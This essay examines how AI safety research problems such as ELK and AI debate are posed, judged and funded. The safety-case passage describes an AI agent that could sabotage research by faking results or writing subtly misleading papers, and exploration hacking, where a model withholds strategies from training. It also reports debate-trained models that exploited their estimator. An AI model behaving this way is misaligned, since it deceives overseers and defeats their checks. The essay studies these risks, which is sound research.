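Christiano and colleagues describe ELK as much narrower than alignment. They set aside, among other things, the complexity and incoherence of human values, the incentives of powerful optimisers, the meaning of "agency" and "corrigibility", and how to design an AI system that is good at philosophy. They argue that it is hard to solve such problems, or even to know what a solution should do, before meeting a concrete situation that requires one. Some of these problems will probably come up during work on ELK, and researchers will then have a better idea of what they need.

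The hope that narrow answers are enough for safety relies on people's future selves to settle the hardest questions. Those future selves might make mistakes, and small errors could accumulate over generations. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already run this risk without AI, because everyone's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. This reply is weaker if AI systems can influence people's development unnoticed, which is one of the dangers that would remain even if ELK were solved.

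The narrow version can be a good place to start, whether or not solving it is enough. Similarly, a mathematician may prove a statement for the smallest case and then show that each case implies the next. Without that second step, even a long run of successes can be misleading. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

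A narrow problem is a good base case if any method that fails on it would also fail on the broad problem. ELK is a good base case because it is limited to the most straightforward questions, so even negative results are useful. If Turner is right, building a perfect judge is a worse base case, because failing to build one would be little evidence about whether developers could give an AI system good values in some other way.

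A solution to the narrow problem also has to carry over to the original one, so it is a bad sign if the solution depends on a feature that only the narrow problem has. For example, a reporter that worked only because the predictor was a tidy Bayes net would be of little use for a messy neural network. Christiano and colleagues expect to test any solution for simple predictors on a wide range of messier ones, and think this will eventually require experiments.

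It is a good sign when people who narrow a problem write down what they have left out and how they plan to return to it. The list of omissions and the plan for Cakey do this for ELK, although several steps of the plan are very rough. The further narrowing within ELK is less reassuring. Christiano and colleagues distrust research that assumes either ontology identification or learned optimisation (the possibility that a model contains its own goal-directed search) is solved in order to study the other, because both kinds of research may miss the real difficulty. But nearly all of their report is about ontology identification, and they could not say whether it made up 50% or 5% of what remained of ELK, so solving it completely might still leave most of that work undone.

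The clearest sign that a precise problem has lost part of the original is that people stop working on the part left out, or can no longer explain how their results would help with it. A funder can check for this by counting the people working on each part and asking grant-holders how their work would help with the original problem. In 2022, researchers on ELK could have answered with the plan for Cakey. ARC's researchers would find it harder today to explain how estimating the outputs of random networks would help with ELK's vault problem, because the link they had in mind, mechanistic anomaly detection, is still not a well-defined problem.

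## How can anyone judge tractability and importance before there is a solution?

A problem statement can accurately describe the worry behind it even if the problem is impossible to solve or solving it would hardly reduce the risk. People choosing what to work on have to guess whether the problem can be solved and how much a solution would help. The researchers who posed ELK wrote down their guesses.

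### A forecast about ELK

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about making "significant progress" by the end of 2022, either by getting closer to a solution or by understanding why the problem is so difficult. Christiano gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change their picture, and a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) at first thought the core of the problem in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" was finding any loss function that prefers the direct translator to the human simulator. By the time ARC published the report, several of its techniques seemed to do this in the simplest version of the counterexample, so it no longer knew whether there was one fundamental difficulty or only many technical ones. ARC expected rapid incremental progress, and thought that if it did get stuck, the problem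 would look very different by then.

A year later there was no solution, but ARC had a new plan. In December 2022, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the plan into three steps: define what counts as an explanation, find sufficiently specific explanations of a model's important behaviours, and check whether a given explanation accounts for a particular case of a behaviour. ARC expected significant progress on the first and third steps within six months, but had no simple argument for why the second should be tractable. The third step is central to mechanistic anomaly detection, which nobody had turned into a well-defined conjecture by mid-2026. The first step went somewhat better, though ARC had no benchmark for its explanations until it began comparing them with sampling.

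ARC had also found a possible reason the problem is hard. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers the possibility that a diamond could appear on camera through two different mechanisms that no efficient procedure can tell apart. It gives some reasons to think such pairs could exist in theory, and discusses four ways to deal with sensor tampering even if they do. This is a clearer account of what might be wrong than the ELK report gave, but nobody has shown that the obstacle arises in a realistic predictor.

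Whether the forecast came true depends on what "significant" and "qualitatively" mean, and nobody had written that down. Even if we count the year as a failure, it is weak evidence about Christiano's judgement. A pessimist who had put the chance of major progress at 5% would have expected a failure with probability 0.95, compared with Christiano's 0.75, so one failure favours the pessimist by a factor of only about 1.27 (0.95 ÷ 0.75). It would take thirteen independent failures in a row to favour the pessimist by 20 to 1.

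The case casts doubt on one reason for optimism. Christiano and colleagues took their quick progress through the builder-breaker game as a sign that progress would continue, but rejecting ideas quickly doesn't show that a good one exists. For centuries, geometers could easily check a proposed method for dividing any angle into three equal parts with ruler and compass. Every method failed, and in 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no such method exists.

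### An obstacle that led to a theorem

Research on AI debate offers a more encouraging case. In the usual version, one AI system defends an answer and a second attacks it, focusing on smaller and smaller parts of the argument until a person can judge the part that remains. For example, a system that has written a large change to a program might defend it against a critic until they disagree only about which version of a library the company uses, which the person can check without understanding the rest of the program.

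Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), described tests of debate with people as judges and debaters, mostly on physics questions. They found several ways debaters could cheat and changed the rules to stop them. For instance, to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous wording, they let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater that didn't know how the argument had continued. But they had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can find.

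It is possible to prove that a number isn't prime without finding a factor. If 15 were prime, dividing 2¹⁴ by 15 would leave a remainder of 1. But 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 is not prime. Similar tests work quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows an efficient way to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer.

Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime. It divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. The honest debater has run a primality test and knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to know which. If the honest debater challenges the wrong interval, it loses.

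Barnes and Christiano didn't think this argument would fool a judge for long, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than running the test. A judge had no such clue with the physics arguments. An honest argument could also be long and fail if one step was wrong. A judge who checked a few steps would find no errors in the honest argument and almost certainly none in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust only arguments small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless they had many flaws.

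Five years later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed what the second debater has to do. It no longer has to find the error. The first debater, the prover, breaks the question down, and the second, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if a random draw with that probability matches its answer.
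2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw picks one combination, and a fixed rule works out what it implies for the question. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The estimator's payoff is the reverse.
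5. The prover picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim with larger rewards.
6. At the last level, a person's judgement replaces the random draw.

Suppose the prover divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals. The estimator knows that the smallest factor is in one of them but not which one, so it gives each interval a 10% chance. The prover picks an interval and says that 10% is too high. For simplicity, suppose a judge can check that interval directly. Nine times out of ten, the smallest factor isn't there and the prover gains 0.1. One time out of ten, it is there and the prover loses 0.9. The average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so the dishonest prover gets nothing from an error it can't locate.

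### What the theorem needs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with d levels. An honest prover that can answer every subclaim will earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful the estimator is. And for any prover there is an estimator that holds its average reward to at most

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η can be as small as one likes if the estimator may use more computation. With ρ = 2 and d = 3, an honest prover earns at least 1/16, while one that is right 60% of the time can earn hardly more than 0.6/16.

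The number ρ measures how fragile an argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. A critic would have to discredit 10 of the 40 to remove the majority. If the critic picks those 10 at random, each of the 40 has a 25% chance of being discredited and the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. But if an argument has 40 steps and needs all of them, an error in one random step is enough to break it, so each step has only a 2.5% chance of being wrong and ρ is 40.

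This matters for training because the developer must run roughly ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. With three levels, that is 64 debates for the drug and 64,000 for the 40-step chain.

Only the first result, about honest provers, needs stability. A prover with an unstable argument may lose even when it is right, because the protocol cannot tell true unstable arguments from false ones. Mathematical proofs are typically unstable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the proofs in Lean and debate the rest of the argument.

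In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes, who had described the obstacle with Christiano, was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes had always seen the difficulty as telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but then also loses the honest arguments that look the same. Barnes added that even a protocol that could make this distinction wouldn't fully solve ELK, because a model may know things for which there is no argument that people can understand.

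I think Barnes is right about this, but the theorem is still progress. Researchers could not previously say which arguments debate could handle, and now they have a condition they can try to weaken.

The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but constructing it as the proof does requires the correct answers, so training would have to find it some other way. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on this kind of debate, and the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. This is one experiment with models of limited capacity, but it concerns training, which the theorem doesn't cover.

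The first version of the main theorem was also wrong, because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Three theoretical computer scientists, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error and became co-authors.

### Finding problems by writing a safety case

A theorem can show that a problem was tractable, but not that it was worth solving. In its 2025 research agenda, the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) proposed a way to judge whether a problem is worth solving. The team sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and looks for claims that nobody can yet support. It then tries to state each gap as a problem for an existing discipline, such as complexity theory or cognitive science, so that researchers there can work on it without first learning all of alignment.

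*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works through an example in which an AI company uses an AI agent to do research in a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the datacentre. The agent could sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The argument that it won't has four main claims.

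The first is that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well. The main threat is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues need evidence that the agent hasn't passed up large rewards in this way, and they don't know how to get it. They still prefer this problem to detecting "scheming", because it concerns performance against a clear objective and doesn't require a definition of scheming.

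The second claim is that playing the game well means giving correct answers. To support it, Buhl and colleagues imagine a debate that follows every possible argument and counterargument to the end and asks a judge about each one. This debate would be far too large to run, so a real debate must give nearly the same answers, which obfuscated arguments could prevent. The imaginary debate must also give true answers, even if it contains slight errors. That requires judges who aren't systematically wrong, and it requires stability, for which the sketch leaves the evidence box blank.

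The third claim is that the agent won't become much less honest while it is being used. The company keeps training it on debates about its current work, so its incentives stay the same.

The last claim is that a few errors can't do unacceptable harm. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and the earlier claims limit its errors to 1%. It then makes at most about 10 bad moves, which is safe if effective sabotage would take 50. But the agent might choose its errors carefully, or coordinate them with later runs. It could also write papers in which every sentence is true but the overall impression is misleading. This last possibility leads to a problem the team calls unexploitable search, which is how to make a system choose at random among equally good answers so that it can't use the choice for its own purposes.

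### Borrowed importance

The stability problem is important because of its place in the sketch's argument about AI sabotage, though a mathematician asked to prove the theorem may not see the connection. Without stability, debate may be unable to answer the questions people need it for. Without debate, nobody can reward the agent for correct answers, and the company can't trust the research if the answers aren't correct.

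The importance of establishing one claim in an argument depends on the other claims too. Suppose an argument needs four independent claims to hold, three with an 80% chance each and one with a 10% chance. The whole argument then has about a 5% chance of holding (0.8³ × 0.1). Making one of the stronger claims certain would raise this to 6.4%, while making the weakest claim certain would raise it to 51%. But the weakest claim is often the one researchers least know how to support.

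A problem that matters only to one argument loses its importance if that argument fails. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems for specialists, asks whether anyone can remove a factor from the bound on the estimator's size, or prove that the factor is necessary. The question is good and precise, but answering it won't improve safety if training never finds such an estimator. Exploration hacking is different, because it could undermine almost any method that relies on rewarding a capable model. One commenter on the agenda, who didn't expect debate to work out, was glad that it still led to problems of this more general kind. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, agreed that this was important.

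Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument isn't strong with current techniques and that its last two claims fail where a single error could be disastrous. Irving and others have since left to found Resolution, a non-profit that pursues several approaches at once because its founders don't know of any that is highly likely to succeed alone. Anyone in that position should prefer problems that appear in several arguments.

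A sketch may also lead researchers to overlook dangers it doesn't mention. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from practice in industries where failures can kill people. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas alignment researchers have mostly used it to justify a system after development. A sketch that starts from debate will help researchers find the gaps in debate, but the largest gaps in a company's safety may be elsewhere.

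### Notions too large to define first

The problems on UK AISI's lists vary a lot in precision. Some refer to a particular theorem, while others ask for a definition. AISI acknowledged that many were not yet concrete enough to work on, but thought that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment using only the existing problems.

One of the problems is to define honesty as something weaker than correctness, so that a debate could at least return a model's best guess when it can't find the right answer. In UK AISI's first attempt, a model is honest, roughly, if no small procedure built from its own abilities can tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones much better than chance. This is close to ELK's condition that a model must not give an answer it knows to be worse than another, but it replaces "know" with something a complexity theorist can work with.

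Another problem is deciding when pieces of evidence are independent. Sixty studies of a drug are much less convincing if they all used the same patients. In the 2025 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues relied on independent evidence to make arguments stable, and they listed the difficulty of verifying that independence as an open problem. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a post by someone who doesn't work on debate, takes up this problem.

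The commenter who welcomed the more general problems doubted that this approach could work for everything. People can define a fuzzy notion if they keep it small and take the rest of the world for granted, but some notions expand to include the whole alignment problem. The commenter gave the example of systematic human error, since any error might count as systematic if you model people in enough detail. To say which of people's judgements are mistakes, one would need an account of what they ought to have judged. The commenter thought such a notion was too hard to define before using it, and that researchers should study how to build it up safely or get it from other learned processes.

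Irving replied that a protocol doesn't need a full account of human error. It can assume that people answer some small fraction of its questions wrongly, without assuming anything about which ones. The protocol then checks whether errors on that fraction could change the answer, and reports uncertainty if they could. Suppose a debate relies on 100 human judgements, of which up to 3 may be wrong. A conclusion that 60 of them support and 40 oppose would survive any 3 errors, but one error could overturn a conclusion that depends on a single judgement, so the protocol would report uncertainty in that case.

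Irving admitted that this is still a big assumption about people, though a weaker one than assuming they have no bias. The assumption fails if people are wrong more often than the protocol allows, and someone has to choose that limit. I find the reply convincing for human error, because the protocol only needs a number for how often people are wrong. The reply helps much less with a notion like what people would want after long reflection, because it is hard to see what number could stand in for the definition.

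### Signs of tractability

ELK and the debate problem shared some promising features, so those features can't explain why only one of the problems led to a theorem of this kind within a few years. In both, a newcomer could follow a small example, outsiders could see why a proposal failed, and researchers could reject ideas quickly. These features make a problem pleasant to work on, and perhaps they are necessary, but ELK shows they aren't enough.

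One of the debate problem's two further advantages was that it already had a partial solution. In 2024, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras had shown how to avoid obfuscated arguments if the debaters write out their whole argument for a judge to check. This method was inefficient, but it worked, and researchers could try to make it more efficient. ELK had promising techniques in 2021, but nobody could show, even for a restricted version of the problem, that training would produce the direct translator.

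The other advantage was that a neighbouring field had the right tool. The estimator doesn't have to know the truth if the prover can't tell the estimator's probabilities from the truth, and Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had studied a very similar idea in 2021 for different reasons. Their work hadn't been published in 2020, so nobody could have been sure then that it would help. But the obstacle was already about what debaters with limited computing power can find, which is the kind of question complexity theorists study, whereas no field yet had tools for working out what a model knows.

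I have only two cases, and I chose the second because it had produced a theorem. Still, a funder can look for both advantages before anyone has solved the problem by asking an applicant for the largest special case already solved and the method used to solve it.

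## How have funders judged problem formulations in practice?

The most thorough attempt to judge problem formulations that a funder has published seems to date from 2016, when Open Philanthropy (which became Coefficient Giving in 2025) was deciding how much to give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's main research programme, Agent Foundations, tried to define good reasoning and decision-making for an advanced AI system, and to prove first results about those definitions.

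Open Philanthropy found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate, so it arranged an unusually intensive review. MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers and eight outside experts (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) assessed the four that MIRI had written up. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

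Four of the five results dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to statements that logic already settles but nobody has had time to work out. For example, a digit of π far beyond any that people have computed is already fixed, but a sensible reasoner will give each of the ten possible values a 10% chance. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it requires a probability of 1 for anything provable and 0 for anything refutable.

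### Relevance, progress and fit

The review assessed how relevant the agenda was to reducing risk and how much progress MIRI had made on it. These criteria correspond roughly to importance and tractability.

The reviewers found most of the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial. They agreed most strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning.

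MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, the reviews were weak evidence about the quality of its work. Suppose good work had an 80% chance of leaving such reviewers unimpressed and poor work had a 95% chance. Unimpressed reviews would then be only about 1.2 times as likely for poor work as for good work. But a group doing poor work could make the same prediction.

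Nobody asked the reviewers separately whether the formal problems captured the worries behind them, but several raised the point anyway. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, by MIRI's director, Soares (2016), includes their comments with replies.

One adviser objected to a definition of good reasoning that specified only how a reasoner's probabilities must eventually behave, given unlimited time. A system could meet this definition and still be dangerous on a real computer, because it could treat an unproved claim as certain as long as more computation would correct the mistake. A system could also be safe without detecting some of the patterns the definition requires, provided it measured its own uncertainty accurately. Soares answered that MIRI was trying to fill the most basic gaps in the theory of reasoning and wasn't looking for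 practical algorithms yet.

Another paper was about programs that reason about programs like themselves. A program about to update itself might first look for a proof that the new version will do no harm. If the new version also acts on proofs, the old one has to establish that whatever the new version proves is true, but a theorem by the logician Martin Löb prevents a system of this kind from proving that in general about a system as strong as itself. The paper had the most impressive mathematics of those reviewed, and its only outside reviewer thought that relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. It also drew the plainest doubt about whether its problem was real. One of the internal reviewers thought that "we probably don't live in a world" where the problem matters, because real AI systems will rely on rules of thumb and use logic only when it is useful.

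Soares replied that a rule of thumb probably won't work very well if it approximates something that doesn't work. He also explained that MIRI's researchers usually choose problems by imagining how they would design a safe system with, say, a computer the size of Jupiter, and looking for obstacles they couldn't overcome even then. They don't usually work backwards from an imagined disaster. This is a reasonable way to do basic science, but it deprives a funder of a useful check. Christiano and colleagues could trace each failure in ELK back to a situation people fear, which often wasn't possible for MIRI's problems.

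The reviewers were much better at checking the mathematics. One found several gaps in a proof, and a MIRI researcher soon posted clarifications. There was no comparable way to settle whether the theorem addressed the right problem. Soares attributed much of the disagreement over that question to mathematical intuitions that are very hard to convey.

Before the reviews, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had told Open Philanthropy that impressive proofs were the wrong thing to look for. In Yudkowsky's view, most of the benefit to the world came from stating problems so clearly that people notice nobody has solved them, and the simple core of any solution came second. Yudkowsky's example was utility indifference, the shutdown proposal whose correction term cancels every penalty. Armstrong's original version completely failed, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress, because a student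 who has seen it fail knows not to build an off switch without solving that problem first. Yudkowsky expected reviewers to see a good core idea and think they could have had it themselves. The theoretical computer scientists who signed the 2008 statement had made the same complaint about conference committees.

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave $500,000 instead and said it had strong reservations about the research. It still made a grant partly because it was unsure of its own verdict and few people were clearly qualified to give a better one. It also credited MIRI with publicising and sharpening the value alignment problem, which MIRI had written about in depth as early as 2001. Open Philanthropy's advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some money for that work.

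Part of the grant therefore paid for a problem formulation, about 15 years late. Open Philanthropy didn't say how large a part.

### One enthusiastic review

In 2017, Dewey explained the doubts about importance in more detail, as a personal view. Dewey had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair a real AI system, and so put the chance that MIRI's kind of theory would apply to early advanced AI systems at around one in four. MIRI's work also had fewer advocates among AI researchers than Dewey would have expected if it were very promising. Given both concerns, Dewey estimated that the work had about a 20% chance of helping significantly if it matured and people did little other alignment research. Dewey lowered this estimate to about 10% because other approaches, such as training AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of, might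 make the theory unnecessary.

Dewey still saw reasons to support this work despite the 10% figure. Other funders were likely to neglect it, so Open Philanthropy's money could make more difference there, and Dewey wanted enough of the work to continue for people to find out whether the doubts were mistaken. MIRI already seemed about the right size for that, so Dewey was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

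Soares replied with the example of the programming language C, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length. This seemingly minor decision has been a major source of security holes for decades. Soares expected AI design to involve similar choices, and thought a better basic theory would help with many failures at once. That may well be true, but it gives a funder little basis for a decision, because researchers could claim the same benefit for nearly any fundamental work.

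In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which raised its annual support from $500,000 to $1.25 million. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017), the increase was due largely to one very positive review of MIRI's new work on logical induction, a method for learning to predict the results of computations. The reviewer was an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety. The views of its other advisers still left Open Philanthropy sceptical on balance, but it now had a firmer case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it was less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement.

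One reader can reasonably matter this much when the gain from success would be far larger than the loss from failure. Suppose a research programme is worth 1,000 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With a 1% chance of success, it is worth 10 on average. Evidence that raises the chance to 3% triples that value, even though the programme still has a 97% chance of failing.

A funder who keeps asking will eventually find an enthusiast, even for worthless work. If each qualified reader has a 5% chance of loving such work, a funder who consults thirteen of them has nearly an even chance of finding at least one who does (1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49). Open Philanthropy had apparently consulted other people, since it had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was comparably excited, but it did not say how many.

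In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years. A committee made that decision, and Open Philanthropy wrote that its view of the basic pros and cons was much the same as in its earlier explanations.

### The 2025 call

By 2025 the same funder was choosing problems before it chose researchers. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas, with grants typically between $50,000 and $5 million. Applicants began by submitting 300 words. Open Philanthropy marked eight areas that it was especially eager to fund and three for which it would set a high bar.

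A longer guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), explains each area. In one of the favoured areas, the central question is how to estimate the probability of a rare output when random sampling cannot find it, a question the guide takes word for word from two ARC researchers. Two of the areas marked with a dagger are the ones where a new problem statement would most naturally fit.

| | Estimating rare misbehaviour | Conceptual clarity about AI risk | New moonshots for aligning superintelligence |
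|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | Star | Dagger | Dagger |
| Link to the original worry | A model may behave terribly only in situations that testers can't find | The work should help people think more clearly about future risks and what to do about them | Applicants must explain how the agenda would prevent or avoid scheming if all its bets paid off |
| Tractability | Preferably, brute-force sampling can supply the right answer for comparison | The subject's appeal has exceeded its tractability | The subject has made no clear progress; applicants must argue strongly that the central problems are tractable |
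| Importance | Such situations may become common once people use the model | New research agendas may depend on conceptual progress | Every existing approach may fail |
| What applicants need | Ideally, a strong theoretical background | Deep engagement with earlier arguments and a record of clear writing | A record of progress in a hard field with little feedback, and any expertise the agenda requires |

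Open Philanthropy's guide criticizes conceptual work for having "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". For both conceptual work and moonshots, Open Philanthropy says it may lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from off-target ones, and it encourages applicants who have another option to take it. The third area marked with a dagger, AI systems with more transparent designs, carries a similar warning, so the high bar also applies to some experimental work.

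Open Philanthropy is wary of these subjects because it can't tell who is likely to succeed, and its guide doesn't dismiss them as unimportant. The call argues that many current safety techniques will probably break down as AI becomes much more capable, and that the remedy seems to require fundamental research. The difficulty of predicting who will succeed would also explain why the requirements for conceptual clarity are mostly about the applicant, while the preferences for rare misbehaviour concern the work itself, such as whether anyone can compare an estimate with the truth. When a funder can't judge the answer, it relies on the person's record, which favours people who have already had a chance to build one.

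The estimation problem developed out of ELK, which would have fit this call poorly. The 2021 ELK report had no experiments, no formal definition of knowledge and no solution, so it would probably have counted as conceptual work or as a moonshot. The estimation problem received a star after ARC had specified a precise quantity to estimate and left out human concepts. A researcher who read the two marks as advice would conclude that it is safest to narrow a problem before seeking funding.

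The closest thing to funding for a problem statement is the planning grant described in the guide's section on moonshots. Open Philanthropy expected to consider grants of three or six months, which would let someone write about a proposal in more depth, discuss it with advisers, look for partners and, in rare cases, run a small pilot. A planning grant suits a researcher who has a worry and a rough idea but can't yet say what would count as success. The guide doesn't include planning grants for conceptual clarity, though applicants in that area are at least as likely to need them.

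One researcher who welcomed the call was sad that so little of it was about how to build an aligned system. Most of the areas covered model evaluation or basic science that might be useful later. The researcher would have put more into training methods in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, but conceded that such work needs a lot of computing power, suits large AI companies better and yields fewer papers for the money. Someone else replied that companies would do this research anyway if it made their models more useful and ignore it if it didn't, so a charity should prefer moonshots. The first researcher found it odd to recommend moonshots after objecting that there wasn't time to make ordinary research useful.

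The same critic noticed a gap in the starred problem. Estimating rare misbehaviour makes a model safer only if developers then train the model to lower the estimate, and that training may teach the model to fool the estimator. ARC's plan includes this step, but the call doesn't make it a core requirement. A grant-holder could therefore meet every core requirement with an estimator that stops working as soon as anyone trains against it.

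Open Philanthropy said that its list was biased towards subjects its evaluators knew and was not meant to identify the most important areas.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched its own fund in July 2025 with £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria:

1. *Relevance.* The proposal fits the fund's aims, and its problem statement is well-defined.
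2. *Feasibility.* The objectives and methods are clear, and realistic for the time and money.
3. *Innovation.* The work goes beyond small improvements to what exists.
4. *Actionability.* It will produce tangible outputs, and the applicant explains how people will use them.
5. *Delivery.* The team has the skills and record to do the work, and the budget is reasonable.

Feasibility is close to tractability, and relevance includes part of importance. None of the criteria directly covers whether solving the stated problem would ease the concern behind it, though an assessor could raise this under relevance.

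The application form has a 500-word field called "Problem Statement". AISI suggests that applicants use it to say what problem they want to solve, why it matters, how they would solve it and what is new about their approach. The field is therefore a short research proposal, with perhaps a quarter of it about the problem. The general form of ELK would fit into 500 words, but not the counterexamples that persuaded people it was hard, which take up most of a very long report.

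Applicants who passed this stage spent four weeks refining the full proposal with help from an expert research sponsor. A panel that excluded the sponsors then assessed the proposals separately, and each funder in the coalition could also score them by its own criteria. Open Philanthropy's planning grants would pay people to sharpen an idea, whereas AISI gave them an expert to debate it with. The expert may be more useful than the money to a mathematician who has never worked on alignment.

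AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, and new partners raised the total to £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project. AISI rejected about seven in eight applications at the first stage, which used a short form, and funded most of those that reached the second. If every applicant had used the full word allowance for the problem, deliverables and budget, the assessors would have had 960,000 words to read in the week that the published timetable allowed.

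Two of the projects that AISI describes are examples of the kind that did well. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems, including the question of what a system should remember or deliberately forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training procedure designed so that the chance of ending at any given solution follows a known formula, which might let developers steer training towards safer solutions. Both teams bring a developed tool from another field and look for the part of alignment that it fits. Having such a tool is a good sign that a problem is tractable, as the work on AI debate showed, but a worry for which no field has a tool yet would be at a disadvantage.

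The payment terms may have had a similar effect. AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after reports on agreed milestones. Milestones are easy to write for an experiment. But a researcher testing whether a problem is well posed may find after four months that it isn't, and that result, though useful, is hard to promise in a budget.

AISI announced that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. But by August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely. AISI still expected to run other academic grant programmes.

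### Judges who know the problem

Funders who lack expertise can consult outside experts, but most people who understand a new problem well have worked on it or with those who posed it.

Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers on MIRI in 2016, had thought about the subject for longer than the other three and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that his optimism might come from a deeper understanding of the problem. But he had also collaborated with MIRI, and Open Philanthropy asked for papers by newer staff partly to avoid a conflict of interest.

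Five years later, Christiano was running ARC and posed a problem of his own in the ELK report. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, not ARC, co-wrote the report. She spent about 100 hours on it, mainly to make it understandable to more people. Dewey had spent about as long trying to understand MIRI's agenda, but this time the funder's employee was helping to write the document.

In January 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, published *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, which urged readers to enter. He spent perhaps 20 to 30 hours on his own proposals, though ARC couldn't award him a prize because he sat on its board. He explained in the post that he cared about "esoteric, embryonic areas of theoretical AI research" such as ARC's because he worried that some technical problems would be very hard to discover or solve by experiment.

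Open Philanthropy recommended $265,000 for ARC in March 2022 and, that November, another $1.25 million over two years. The funder's online list of grants, *Alignment Research Center*, showed only these two in mid-2025. Both were for general support, so ARC could spend the money as it chose. The published explanations describe ARC's purpose in a sentence or two and do not assess ELK.

Nothing in these documents suggests that Cotra or Karnofsky acted improperly. ARC kept its board member out of the prize money, and a funder whose staff have spent weeks on a problem probably understands it better than one that relies on strangers. Open Philanthropy was also making many more grants by 2022 and may have had less time to explain each one. But it gave MIRI $500,000 only after twelve people had reviewed MIRI's work, and it published a long list of reservations. It gave ARC, to which it had much closer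 ties, about three times as much with almost no public reasoning. A reader can't tell how much of the difference came from the quality of the problem and how much from familiarity.

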